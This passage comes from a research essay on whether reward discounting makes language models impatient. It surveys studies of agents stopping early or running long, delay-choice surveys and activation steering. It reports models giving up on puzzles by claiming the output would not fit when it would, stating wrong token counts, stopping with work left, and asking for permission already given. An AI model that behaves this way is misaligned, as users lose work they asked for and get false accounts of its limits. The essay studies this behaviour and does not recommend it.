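The trained models' advantage shrank under tight limits on the number of turns, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. Zhu and colleagues didn't use AppWorld or vary γ in training, but their results suggest that pressure to use fewer turns would hurt performance by removing the turns in which the trained agents are most useful.

The same problem occurs in maths. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, argue that a fixed penalty for length suppresses reasoning that hard problems need while leaving unnecessary text on easy ones. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the share of correct attempts and adjusted the penalty to match, which a single γ can't do. This cut about 60% of the tokens on GSM8K but only a little over 20% on AIME 2025, while maintaining or improving accuracy.

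### Did the discount make any of these policies impatient?

A discount clearly changes how many steps a policy takes on the kind of task it trained on. But none of these experiments offered a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, so taking fewer steps doesn't show that a policy prefers the sooner reward. A correct maths answer earned credit only at the end. In AppWorld, an agent could earn partial credit by passing two checks out of three, but it gained nothing by stopping there, because continuing didn't delay or reduce that credit.

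The experiments also tested the models on tasks similar to those used in training. The larger maths models gave shorter answers to problems from other collections, but these were still maths problems. Ma and colleagues compared the two values of γ on tasks with apps that the agents had used in training.

Their pairs of agents, trained identically except for γ, would still suit a direct test. Researchers could offer both agents the choice between the quick patch and the full repair from the bug example. At γ = 0.95, the patch has the higher return (0.49 against 0.38), so an agent that had learned the discount as a preference would choose it. If both agents chose the repair, the discount would have changed their working habits without making them impatient.

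## Do trained models persist on long tasks or stop early?

Companies that sell language models seldom publish the discount factor they train with, but nearly all training frameworks use γ = 1, so their models were probably trained with little or no explicit discount. If this were enough to make a model patient, the model would keep working on a long task for as long as success was possible. Some models do, but others quit early, and many continue well after they have finished the task.

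### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is simple, but the shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for 3 disks and 4,095 for 12. If a model knows the method and has to write out every move, it mainly needs to keep going without making a mistake.

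Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six reasoning models 30 puzzles of each size from 2 to 12 disks, leaving out 9 and 11. In many failed attempts, the model wrote that the list of moves would be too long to print, and stopped. Igbinedion and colleagues use *context anxiety* to mean that a model expresses worry about running out of tokens when it has enough. They used another language model to classify each failure as giving up or inability. The table also shows each model's output limit and roughly how many tokens the 12-disk solution takes.

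| Model | Failures by giving up | Tokens for 12 disks | Output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 102,000 | 64,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 53,000 | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 53,000 | 60,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 53,000 | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 102,000 | 64,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 53,000 | 65,536 |

The 12-disk solution exceeds Claude's token limit by the paper's own count of tokens per move, although the paper describes every puzzle as fitting within the models' limits. A Claude model was therefore right if it called that solution too long. But 12-disk puzzles made up only about a third of Sonnet 3.7's failures. Even if it gave up on all of them, at least 39% of all its failures came from giving up on a puzzle whose solution would have fitted. Sonnet 4.5 had the same limit and rarely gave up, so the limit can't explain why Sonnet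 3.7 gave up more often.

The percentages are rough. On 50 attempts that people also labelled, the automated judge missed 20% of the cases of context anxiety and wrongly flagged 21% of the other attempts. Errors of that size could change the ranking of models with similar scores, but they probably can't explain a gap as wide as 73% versus 5%.

Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that models give up because they overestimate the work. Models overestimated the number of tokens in their answers by about 24% when they had expressed the worry, and underestimated it by about 19% when they hadn't. However, the researchers asked for the estimate after the model had answered, and asked about the answer it had written. A model that had stopped early might give a high number for the same reason that it stopped, so the result doesn't show that overestimates cause early stopping.

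Among attempts by the same model at the same number of disks, accuracy was also 15 percentage points lower when the worry appeared, and correct answers were 54% longer. The difference in length may not be general, because correct answers with the worry were shorter on another task, finding the shortest path across a grid.

The best evidence about causes comes from fine-tuning. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to imitate reasoning that had led to correct solutions and contained no worry about length. They trained it only on puzzles with even numbers of disks, then tested it on odd numbers. The share of attempts that showed the worry fell from 28% to 12% with 5 disks and from 63% to 34% with 7. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83% with 5 disks, but with 7 disks it rose only from one puzzle in 30 to two.

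A second copy learned from unfiltered correct solutions, some of which contained the worry, and its accuracy with 5 disks fell to 47%. Both copies learned only from correct solutions, so the difference in accuracy must come largely from the attitude to length in the examples. This supports the earlier suggestion that a model learns when to stop from demonstrations, and shows that a fairly small amount of training can change this behavior.

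### Do newer agents still stop early?

All six of those models date from 2025. For later models, most of the evidence comes from developers' guides, which describe what staff and customers noticed but rarely how often it happened.

Anthropic uses "context anxiety" to describe agents wrapping up their work as they approach what they take to be the end of their context window, the amount of text a model can hold at once. In a 2026 account of building software for long-running agents, it reports that this tendency was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that summarising the earlier conversation wasn't enough. Engineers had to clear the window and start a fresh agent with written notes on the work so far. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had the same problem with the model. *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, recounts that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many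 tokens it had left and gave exact but incorrect figures. To address this, Cognition switched on a version with a million-token window.

The behaviour largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, the next model Anthropic tried. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that it "was gone", which made the fresh starts unnecessary.

Early stopping later reappeared. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to a model released in June 2026, reports that in very long sessions the model occasionally trims its own work or suggests a new session. This mostly happens when the software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens, so Anthropic advises hiding the countdown or telling the model that it has plenty of room. A dislike of delay wouldn't depend on whether the countdown is visible, so these cases seem to stem from the model's beliefs about the token limit.

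Fable 5 can also stop for reasons unrelated to tokens. Deep into a long session, it occasionally announces its next step and ends its turn without taking it, or asks for permission that it already has. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the same behavior in the next model. Its recommended prompt begins by telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions, and that sentence accounts for much of the prompt's effect. A model that stops to ask only when a user appears available seems to be following a rule about when to consult the user, rather than avoiding a long task.

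Advice to users archived by the newsletter The Code describes something similar in OpenAI's models. According to the advice, GPT-5.6 Sol would continue for long stretches, while the later GPT-6 Astra may finish a first version and return for review with work still to do. Astra also adheres closely to boundaries and may stop when the user would have been happy for it to continue. This is one writer's impression, but it suggests that newer models don't always run for longer.

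The surrounding software can also make an agent persist. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a user can set a check that must pass before the agent's turn ends. If the agent tries to stop and the check fails, the software makes it continue, and lets it stop without passing only after blocking it eight times in a row, according to Anthropic's documentation. An agent could therefore look very persistent in a transcript even though it had tried to stop eight times.

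### Working on after the fix

Running too long is easier to measure than stopping early. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step an agent took on real software bugs, then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each saved version to find when the bug was first fixed. The table gives medians for successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks.

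| Agent's model | First correct fix | Further steps | Share of run after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | step 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | step 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | step 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | step 9 | 6 | 36% |

The agents used about half to two thirds of the extra steps for checks such as running tests, and most of the rest to read more code. They seldom edited the program again. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, depending on the model and the benchmark, the agent later broke the fix and the run ended in failure.

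That risk was small for Qwen3-Coder, which lost about 1% of its correct fixes, while its typical successful run continued for 16 steps. Training on an undiscounted, all-or-nothing reward would therefore only weakly discourage the checking.

Some of these steps were also reasonable, because the agents couldn't see the hidden tests and so couldn't be sure a fix was correct. Qwen3-Coder solved 44% of the tasks, and its first edit was correct in 82% of the runs that reached a correct fix. Over all tasks, then, its first edit was right only about 36% of the time, so it had good reason to check. On tasks in other programming languages, Laguna-XS.2's first edit was wrong in about half of the runs that later reached a correct fix. An agent that always stopped after one edit would have lost those successes.

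That excuse doesn't apply when an agent already has evidence that it can't succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable repair tasks and introduced obstacles, some of which only a person could remove, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. They marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know it needed help, on average after seven or eight steps. Across eight frontier models, 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help reached that point, yet 33.5% used up their budget of 80 steps.

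Chen, Zhao and colleagues blame this persistence on training for completion, since an agent that learned to finish tasks may keep trying when it can't. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the models with versions from before reinforcement learning. They did show that the behaviour is easy to change. When they added a tool for asking a person for help and told the agents that leaving a task unfinished was acceptable, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. A few agents then asked for help too soon, on tasks where a retry would have worked. The models' weights were the same in both conditions, so much of the apparent persistence came from the lack of an acceptable way to stop.

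### When more turns meant less memory

Tencent's *T1* project trained an agent to work in a Linux command line, without discounting (γ = 1) and with a final reward that grew with the number of tests passed. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that the average attempt in one training run grew from 22 turns to 30. This increase alone does not show that the agent was learning to persist.

The real cause was a software fault. Agents on long tasks fill their context windows, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. In this run, the space available didn't match the length of summary requested, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The agent was left with a short fragment of its history, so it repeated work, and more attempts ran out of time. Yang, Shi and colleagues therefore call growth in turns an "ambiguous diagnostic". A length penalty would have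 discouraged the repetition but would not have restored the lost history.

Memory problems probably affect many long runs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 3,100 attempts by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude models, and found that forgetting and faulty planning became the main kinds of failure as tasks got longer. Lost memory can also make an agent stop early, because an agent that starts a new session without its history may see existing progress and declare the whole project finished (ericfode, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*).

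The finished T1 agent took many more turns, and this time the summaries didn't cause the increase. The table compares three stages of the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Stage | Average turns | Solved | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.1 | 43.8% | 56% | 20% |
| After demonstrations | 31.5 | 49.4% | 58% | 30% |
| After reinforcement learning | 94.4 | 64.0% | 78% | 33% |

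Learning from demonstrations made the attempts shorter and more successful. Reinforcement learning then tripled their length. Scores rose by 20 points on medium tasks, so many of the added turns there were probably useful. On hard tasks, scores rose by only 3 points. On six tasks that the agent never solved, it spent between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time.

Of the results here, this one comes closest to showing that undiscounted training makes an agent persist, because it compares the trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning. But an agent that had only learned that more attempts pass more tests would behave the same way, even on tasks where its attempts were hopeless.

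### Could one level of patience explain both faults?

Discounting can't explain why a model gives up on the Tower of Hanoi, because even a small chance of a very late success has positive value at any γ above 0. To explain it by a preference, we would have to assume that the model assigns a negative value to each step, or that earlier training rewarded it for brief, candid refusals.

Suppose each step carries a penalty. An agent abandons a task that it would have a 50% chance of finishing with 20 more steps. This is worthwhile only if the penalty per step is at least 2.5% of the value of a success. On another task, the same agent spends ten steps checking a fix, which raises its chance of success from 95% to 97%. This is worthwhile only if the penalty per step is at most 0.2% of that value, so no single penalty can justify both choices.

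Trained models sometimes stop too early and sometimes do more than the task needs. Fable 5 sometimes stops early in long sessions. At high effort settings, it can also gather more information and deliberate longer than routine work needs, according to Anthropic's guide. Fable 5.1 sometimes asks permission for work the user has already requested, and sometimes fixes nearby code that the user didn't mention.

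An agent with a single level of patience could still show this pattern if it underestimated its chance of completing the long task and overestimated the chance that extra checks would help. These misjudgements would then explain the behaviour, and correcting them would change it without changing how the agent weighs delay.

Models might still have patience in a looser sense, like people, whose patience varies from day to day while their rank relative to others stays roughly the same. If so, models that persist longest on one kind of task would tend to persist longest on others. Qwen3-Coder doesn't fit this pattern neatly. It spent one of the smallest shares of its steps continuing to work after a fix, but when Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave it a way to hand over a task it couldn't finish, it hardly ever used it.

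## What do language models choose between sooner and later rewards?

Researchers have to offer a language model a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one to find out which it would take. Most have taken their questions from psychology and economics, where this is called *intertemporal choice*. Language models looked less patient than people in early studies and more patient in some later ones, but the studies asked different questions and compared the models with different groups of people.

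### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Researchers summarise such choices with a curve that gives the present value of a reward at each delay. Two shapes are common. If $t$ is the delay, exponential discounting multiplies the reward by $\gamma^t$, as a discounted training objective does. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies it by

$$\frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

A larger $k$ means steeper discounting, and $k = 0$ means none.

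In the earlier example, someone is indifferent between 75 dollars now and 100 dollars in 30 days. Solving $75 = 100/(1+30k)$ gives a $k$ of about 0.011 per day, and solving $75 = 100\,\gamma^{30}$ gives a γ of about 0.990 per day. Both curves fit this one answer exactly, so we can't tell from it which is right. For a one-year delay, though, the hyperbolic curve predicts that the person will value the 100 dollars at about 20 dollars now, and the exponential curve predicts 3 dollars. If the person's actual answer is 22 dollars, the exponential curve is far off. A hyperbolic curve with $k = 0.010$ gives 77 dollars at 30 days and 22 dollars at a year, close to both answers. With more delays, researchers choose the $k$ that minimizes the total error.

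Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change its mind merely because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of joining a gym. The reward is $-1$ for joining, $-16$ for exercising at the next step, and $30$ for the benefit one step later. With $k = 1$, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so the agent joins. Once it has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so it goes home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

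If a model had learned an undiscounted objective and applied it to money, its discount curve would be flat, meaning it would value 100 dollars next year as much as 100 dollars today.

### The first models tested

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 22 languages, to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years after that. The tokens were an imaginary currency, used to avoid naming a national one. The extra tokens corresponded to interest of 5% to 200% a year.

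GPT-3.5 chose the larger reward 22% of the time, and raising the interest rate from 5% to 200% made almost no difference. The amounts did affect its choices when both rewards came at the same time. It seems to have compared the dates first and used the amounts only if the dates were equal, so no discount curve describes its choices.

GPT-4's choices did depend on the interest offered for waiting, but it chose the larger, later reward only 16% of the time. Its estimated discount rate was roughly 170% to 220% a year. At those rates, 100 tokens in a year are worth 31 to 37 tokens now. The human studies that Goli and Singh used for comparison all found rates below 100%. When they asked GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before answering, it chose the larger reward 34.5% of the time, and its estimated rate fell to about 120% to 150%.

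Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different procedure in *LLM economicus?*. They offered models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller amount immediately. They first checked that a model preferred some money to none and that its valuations fell steadily with delay. Only three of the nine models passed, and all three discounted more steeply than people.

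These models are all old now, so the results are mainly useful as history. They do show how much a measured preference can change when a model is asked to think aloud.

### GPT-4o's curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse, although they left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

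They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but this doesn't follow from the shape of the discount curve alone. Under a hyperbolic curve with $k = 1$ per month, a reward in five years is worth less than 2% of the same reward now. Under an exponential curve that loses 1% a month, it is worth 55%. The hyperbolic discounter is far less patient throughout those five years.

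GPT-4o's curve has the shape that psychologists usually find in people, rather than the flat curve we would expect from an undiscounted objective or the exponential curve we would expect from a discounted one. This suggests that the model learned its preference from human text.

### A questionnaire and a search give different answers

The more recent study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues is the main evidence that models are more patient than people. They used a standard set of 27 questions, one of which offers a choice between 31 dollars today and 85 dollars in a week. The first four rows of the table give the estimates of $k$, with human figures from earlier research. The last two rows come from a second method, described below. I added the present value of 100 dollars that each $k$ implies.

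| | $k$ per day | 100 dollars in 30 days | 100 dollars in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $95 | $63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 | $52 |
| People (control group) | 0.013 | $72 | $17 |
| People with heroin dependence | 0.025 | $57 | $10 |
| Qwen3-4B, second method (median) | 0.018 | $65 | $13 |
| Qwen3-8B, second method (median) | 0.057 | $37 | $5 |

The human benchmark changed between 2023 and 2026, so the difference in results doesn't necessarily mean that models became more patient. At a delay of 160 days, the control group's $k$ of 0.013 makes 100 dollars worth about 32 dollars now, while GPT-4's discount rate in 2023, taken as 200% a year, makes it worth about 62 dollars. The GPT-4 that Goli and Singh found impatient would therefore count as patient compared with this control group. Estimates of human discounting depend heavily on the amounts, delays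 and wording, so comparing models with people is informative only when both answer the same questions.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues' second method produced very different results for the same two Qwen models. For each question, they kept the immediate amount and the delay fixed and varied the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model's answer changed. The average $k$ was about 0.08 for both models, roughly six times the human figure. A few extreme answers raised the 4B model's average, but its median was still slightly above the human figure. For the 8B model, they found such an amount on only eight of the 27 questions.

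The models' choices may depend mostly on the size of the gain and little on the delay. Suppose a model chooses the later reward only when it is at least 50% larger, however long the delay. That threshold implies a $k$ of 0.07 at a delay of one week and 0.003 at 160 days. A researcher could then make the model look impatient by choosing short delays, or patient by choosing long ones.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found something even stranger in Qwen3-4B. They varied the delay $d$ and the percentage premium $r$ for waiting, and fitted the probability of choosing the later reward as

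$$P_{\text{later}} = \sigma(b_0 + b_d\,d + b_p\,r),$$

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model dislikes delay, $b_d$ is negative, and it needs a larger premium to wait longer. Qwen3-4B needed a smaller one. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, with only weak discounting at short delays. A model that charges less for a longer wait isn't especially patient, because patience would make it nearly indifferent to the delay, not attracted to it.

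### Reasoning before answering

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had opposite effects on the two Qwen models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested. The 4B model became more rigid. It had a flipping point on only 10 questions, down from 26, mostly because it kept choosing the immediate money. It chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week. When the later amount was smaller, it had cited possible inflation as a reason not to wait.

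The 8B model's number of flipping points rose from 8 to 12, which suggests that its choices depended more on the amounts. Its average $k$ barely changed, so reasoning didn't make it more patient in general. The model showed the striking patience that the paper reports when the researchers told it to answer as a heroin-dependent patient. It then chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often explaining that waiting would help with its recovery. It once chose to wait 117 days for the same amount it could have had immediately. People who are dependent on heroin are less patient than other people, so the model seems to have drawn on advice about addiction, not on how people with an addiction choose.

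The reasoning didn't always match the choice. In the same role, the 4B model produced almost identical arguments for taking 47 dollars today whether the later offer was 924 or 925 dollars, but it chose the immediate money when the offer was 924 dollars and the later money when it was 925.

### When the larger reward arrives too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a stated deadline into account. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Most questions included a date by which the money had to be useful. If that deadline is one, two or five years away, only the smaller reward arrives in time, so the right answer doesn't depend on patience.

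Most of the models did badly. The original Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year reward 82% of the time when the deadline was two years away. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose it about half the time because it almost always took whichever option was listed first. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models followed a simple rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option", without reasoning about whether the money would arrive. The evidence for this is weak because the larger reward always arrived at ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would also switch at exactly that point. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing the arrival date.

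The questions without a deadline are better evidence of what models prefer. The table shows how often four models chose the ten-year reward when it was listed second and when it was listed first.

| Model | Ten-year reward second | Ten-year reward first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 usually preferred to wait. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 mostly chose whichever option was listed second, so an average of about 60% for the later reward would be almost no evidence of their attitude to time. GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year reward 62.5% of the time when it was 100,000 dollars and every time when it was 300,000 dollars. These amounts correspond to growth of about 18% and 33% a year. This pattern is coherent and fairly patient, although three reward sizes are too few to determine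 a whole curve.

The two versions of Qwen3-4B are the same size but were trained differently after pretraining, and their answers to the deadline questions differ greatly. Later training can clearly change how a model handles time. But the versions differ in many ways, so we can't use this comparison to determine what a discount factor does.

### Steering a model toward the future

Two teams changed models' time preferences without retraining the models. They used *contrastive activation addition*, which starts with pairs of answers that differ in one respect, in this case a short-term and a long-term answer to the same question. The teams recorded the model's internal activity for each answer and used the difference to find a direction that separates short-term from long-term answers. They then added a multiple of that direction to the model's activity while it wrote.

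In June 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues reported that this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Pushing slightly harder made the model's text worse.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, got larger effects in Qwen3-32B and tested them on a different kind of question. They found the steering direction using pairs such as what a team can deliver in the next 30 days and what position it wants in ten years. They then asked the model to choose between one sum now and another after a delay, which ranged from an hour to ten years. The table shows how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to be indifferent between the two, averaged over 12 delays.

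| Steering | Ratio at indifference | Later sum chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Toward the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

Random directions of the same size had smaller effects, with no consistent sign, so the result wasn't just a consequence of disturbing the network. The disturbance was still large, at 36% to 63% of the activity's normal size, depending on the layer.

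Moderate steering toward the long term also helped the model's travel plans pass more common-sense checks, while steering toward the short term made them pass fewer. This is some evidence that strategic advice, financial choices and planning share a component inside the model, which is roughly what we'd expect if the model had a disposition. However, the long-term answers used to find the direction also tend to be more abstract and preventive, so Mráz and Shenk warn that the direction may represent more than time. They also didn't test whether the steered model would itself take more steps to get a larger reward.

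### Waiting for a marshmallow

In the Stanford marshmallow experiments, a child could eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, turned this into a game of 20 steps. At each step, the model wrote that it would either wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating gave 1 point and ended the game, while waiting to the end gave 2 points. The model had to go through the delay, unlike when it answers a question about money next month, but each step needed only a short message.

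Across eight models and 84,540 runs, agents waited to the end 82.4% of the time. An agent with a constant discount factor should wait if $2\gamma^{20} > 1$, which means γ is above about 0.966 per step. The 82.4% figure doesn't by itself show that most of the agents had a γ above that value and the rest had one below it.

Discounting alone can't explain the timing of the failures. With $n$ steps left, waiting is worth twice the discount factor for a delay of $n$ steps, which rises as the end approaches. So an agent that prefers to wait at the start should prefer it even more strongly later, whether its discounting is exponential or hyperbolic. If discounting were the only cause, agents would eat immediately or never, but only about a third of the agents that ate did so at the first opportunity.

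Many of these choices probably came from the roles the researchers assigned. In 15 of every 16 conditions, they gave the agent an age, an attitude to sweets, or both. Impulse or craving made up 54% of the reasons "children" gave for eating, but only 19% of those "seniors" gave. The "seniors" mostly weighed pros and cons. Agents that ate late in the game more often mentioned fatigue or boredom.

A companion study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and found that 75.9% of agents waited to the end. Nearly all waited when they were given neither an age nor an attitude to sweets. Requiring agents to question themselves before each decision made them more likely to eat.

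So without a role to play, at least one model will almost always wait through 20 steps that take little effort to double its score. This fits an undiscounted preference, but a much simpler explanation is that the model could have learned the right answer from accounts of the well-known marshmallow experiment, most of which treat waiting as the admirable choice. It could have done this without any general tendency to accept delay.

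### Whose preference is it?

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller amount in one week. It lowered the smaller amount a cent at a time to find when each model would switch to waiting. One model, apparently from DeepSeek, switched when the smaller amount fell to 14 cents. If it discounted at the same rate over a whole year, it would value 100 dollars due in a year at less than a dollar today.

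When the researchers asked the model how it knew what it would prefer, it replied that it had no personal preferences or use for money and had based its answer on "a model of common human decision-making". We can't rely on this explanation, because models can invent explanations afterwards. But it is plausible, and it fits the way that assigned roles changed the choices in other studies. A person might well take 15 cents next week over 20 cents in a month because the amounts are too small to be worth remembering.

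Some studies used prompts that came close to asking the model to imitate a person. Goli and Singh told GPT to assume it was a survey participant. Mráz and Shenk instead wrote as a user asking for advice, so the answers may reflect the model's estimate of what is good for the user. A model could be patient in its own work and still advise a user to take the money now.

Mazyaki and colleagues also added one sentence telling each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented. This shifted the preferences of DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini across nearly the whole range the questions could measure. Most of the other models shifted much less, and GPT-4o sometimes shifted in the opposite direction from the instruction. If one sentence can change a model's preference as much as it did for DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, the preference measured without it isn't a fixed property of the model.

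Money also differs from reward in an episode because people can invest it. Someone who doesn't mind waiting should still prefer 100 dollars now to 103 dollars in a year if a bank pays 5%. GPT-4's explanations to Goli and Singh often mentioned investment and urgent needs. Neither consideration applies to a coding agent deciding whether to spend 15 more steps on a bug.

### Impatience or fear of failure?

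Even if a model acts on its own preferences, it may not be possible to infer them from its choices. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer the rewards an agent values from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate studied how far this can succeed when the agent doesn't discount exponentially.

They distinguish three ways such an agent could handle the gym problem. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it joins and exercises. A *naive* agent ignores that its preferences will change, so it joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it doesn't join. All three have the same rewards and discount curve but behave differently.

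Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose a sophisticated agent stays away from the gym, and we know that its $k$ is 1. It would do so whether the benefit of exercise was worth 30 to it, as before, or only 10, so we can't infer the value from its behaviour. Without discounting, it would join if the benefit was worth 30, because $-1 - 16 + 30 = 13$, but not if it was worth 10, because $-1 - 16 + 10 = -7$.

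This is a simplified case, because an observer who saw exactly how often the agent chose each option could tell these two apart. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment with a limited number of steps, the problem remains even with that information, so watching the agent for longer in the same environment doesn't help. For any set of rewards, there is another that leads to exactly the same choice probabilities under the agent's own discounting but to different ones under another discount curve. This holds whenever the two curves discount the first step of delay by different amounts.

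The theorem assumes that the observer knows the discounting and is trying to find the rewards. Researchers who test language models instead state the rewards and try to find the discounting. This is easier, but they have to know how likely the model thinks it is to receive each reward.

In the earlier bug example, a quick patch is worth 0.6 at step 5 and a full repair is worth 1 at step 20. An agent that takes the patch might be impatient, with a γ below 0.967, or it might not discount at all but expect each of the 15 extra steps to carry more than a 3.3% risk of losing everything. Error risk acts as an implicit discount, so the two agents would make the same choices however we varied the payoffs and the number of steps.

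Fear of failure can even produce a hyperbolic curve. A constant risk $h$ at each moment gives the exponential curve $e^{-ht}$. Now suppose that the agent doesn't know $h$, and that its uncertainty follows an exponential distribution with mean $k$. Its expected chance of getting the reward is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-h/k}\,e^{-ht}\,dh = \frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

GPT-4o's curve would also fit a model that has no preference for sooner rewards but is uncertain whether later ones will arrive. GPT-4's explanations mentioned risk and uncertainty more often as the delay grew, which gives this interpretation some support, though the explanations may imitate what people write.

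To tell whether an agent is impatient or avoiding the risk of failure, researchers have to vary the delay and the risk independently. In one version, the agent could start an automatic repair that is certain to work but requires waiting 15 steps. An impatient agent would still take the patch, while an agent that was only avoiding the risk of its own mistakes would wait, provided it believed the guarantee. In another version, the full repair could take no longer than the patch but sometimes fail. Researchers could also ask the agent to estimate its chance of success before it chooses. Such estimates would also help explain why some models give up on long puzzles that they have enough room to finish.

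### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies trained a model with and without a discount and then offered it choices between sooner and later rewards, and there appears to be no other published experiment that did.

A good version would train three copies of one base model. The first would learn coding tasks through reinforcement learning with γ = 1. The second would train in the same way with a lower γ, such as 0.95 per step. The third would only imitate the first copy's successful attempts. All three would see the same tasks, and the reward would be 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that none would practise giving up a smaller reward for a larger one. The update rule shouldn't divide by the length of an attempt, because that would add its own bias.

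A score stated in the prompt may have no effect on a model if such scores have never affected its reward. Before the main training, the researchers could therefore train the base model on tasks where the prompt offers different scores for two equally long pieces of work. The model would learn to pursue the higher score without learning anything about delay.

Researchers would then test all three copies and the base model on explicit trade-offs in kinds of work they hadn't practised, such as planning a trip or cleaning up a spreadsheet. For example, an agent could submit a rough version now for 0.6 points or do 15 more steps of work for 1 point. Researchers would vary the terms of the choice and include versions in which success is guaranteed. They would make the agent carry out the extra steps and also ask it the usual questions about money, to see whether the two measures agree.

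An agent that had learned γ = 0.95 as a preference would take a smaller, sooner reward over a larger one 15 steps later whenever the smaller was worth more than 46% of the larger, while an agent that had learned γ = 1 would always choose the larger. If all three copies chose as the base model does, their time preference would come from pretraining and earlier fine-tuning. If the two copies trained by reinforcement learning agreed with each other but differed from the base model, then learning to finish tasks would have changed their patience, and the discount factor would have made no difference.

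Comparing the first copy with the imitation copy helps to explain any patience in the first. If the two are equally patient, a model can learn the habit from the transcripts alone, without the reward. If only the first is patient, something about learning from its own successes and failures must have caused the difference.

The test would take fairly little compute, since telling a 50% rate of waiting from a 60% rate requires about 390 independent choices per copy. Training would take more, because results like Ma and colleagues' vary so much between runs that each version would need several training runs.

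## Would patience learned in training carry over to new tasks or past the episode?

Suppose undiscounted training on bug fixes taught a coding agent to pass up a quick patch for a full repair. When the agent later plans a trip, it might again hold out for the better result, or it might have learned to wait only when it works on code. Waiting on the new task would require only a general habit. The agent might also put effort into how well the code will work next month, after the episode has ended, but that would require a goal that training never rewarded.

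### One general habit or many narrow ones

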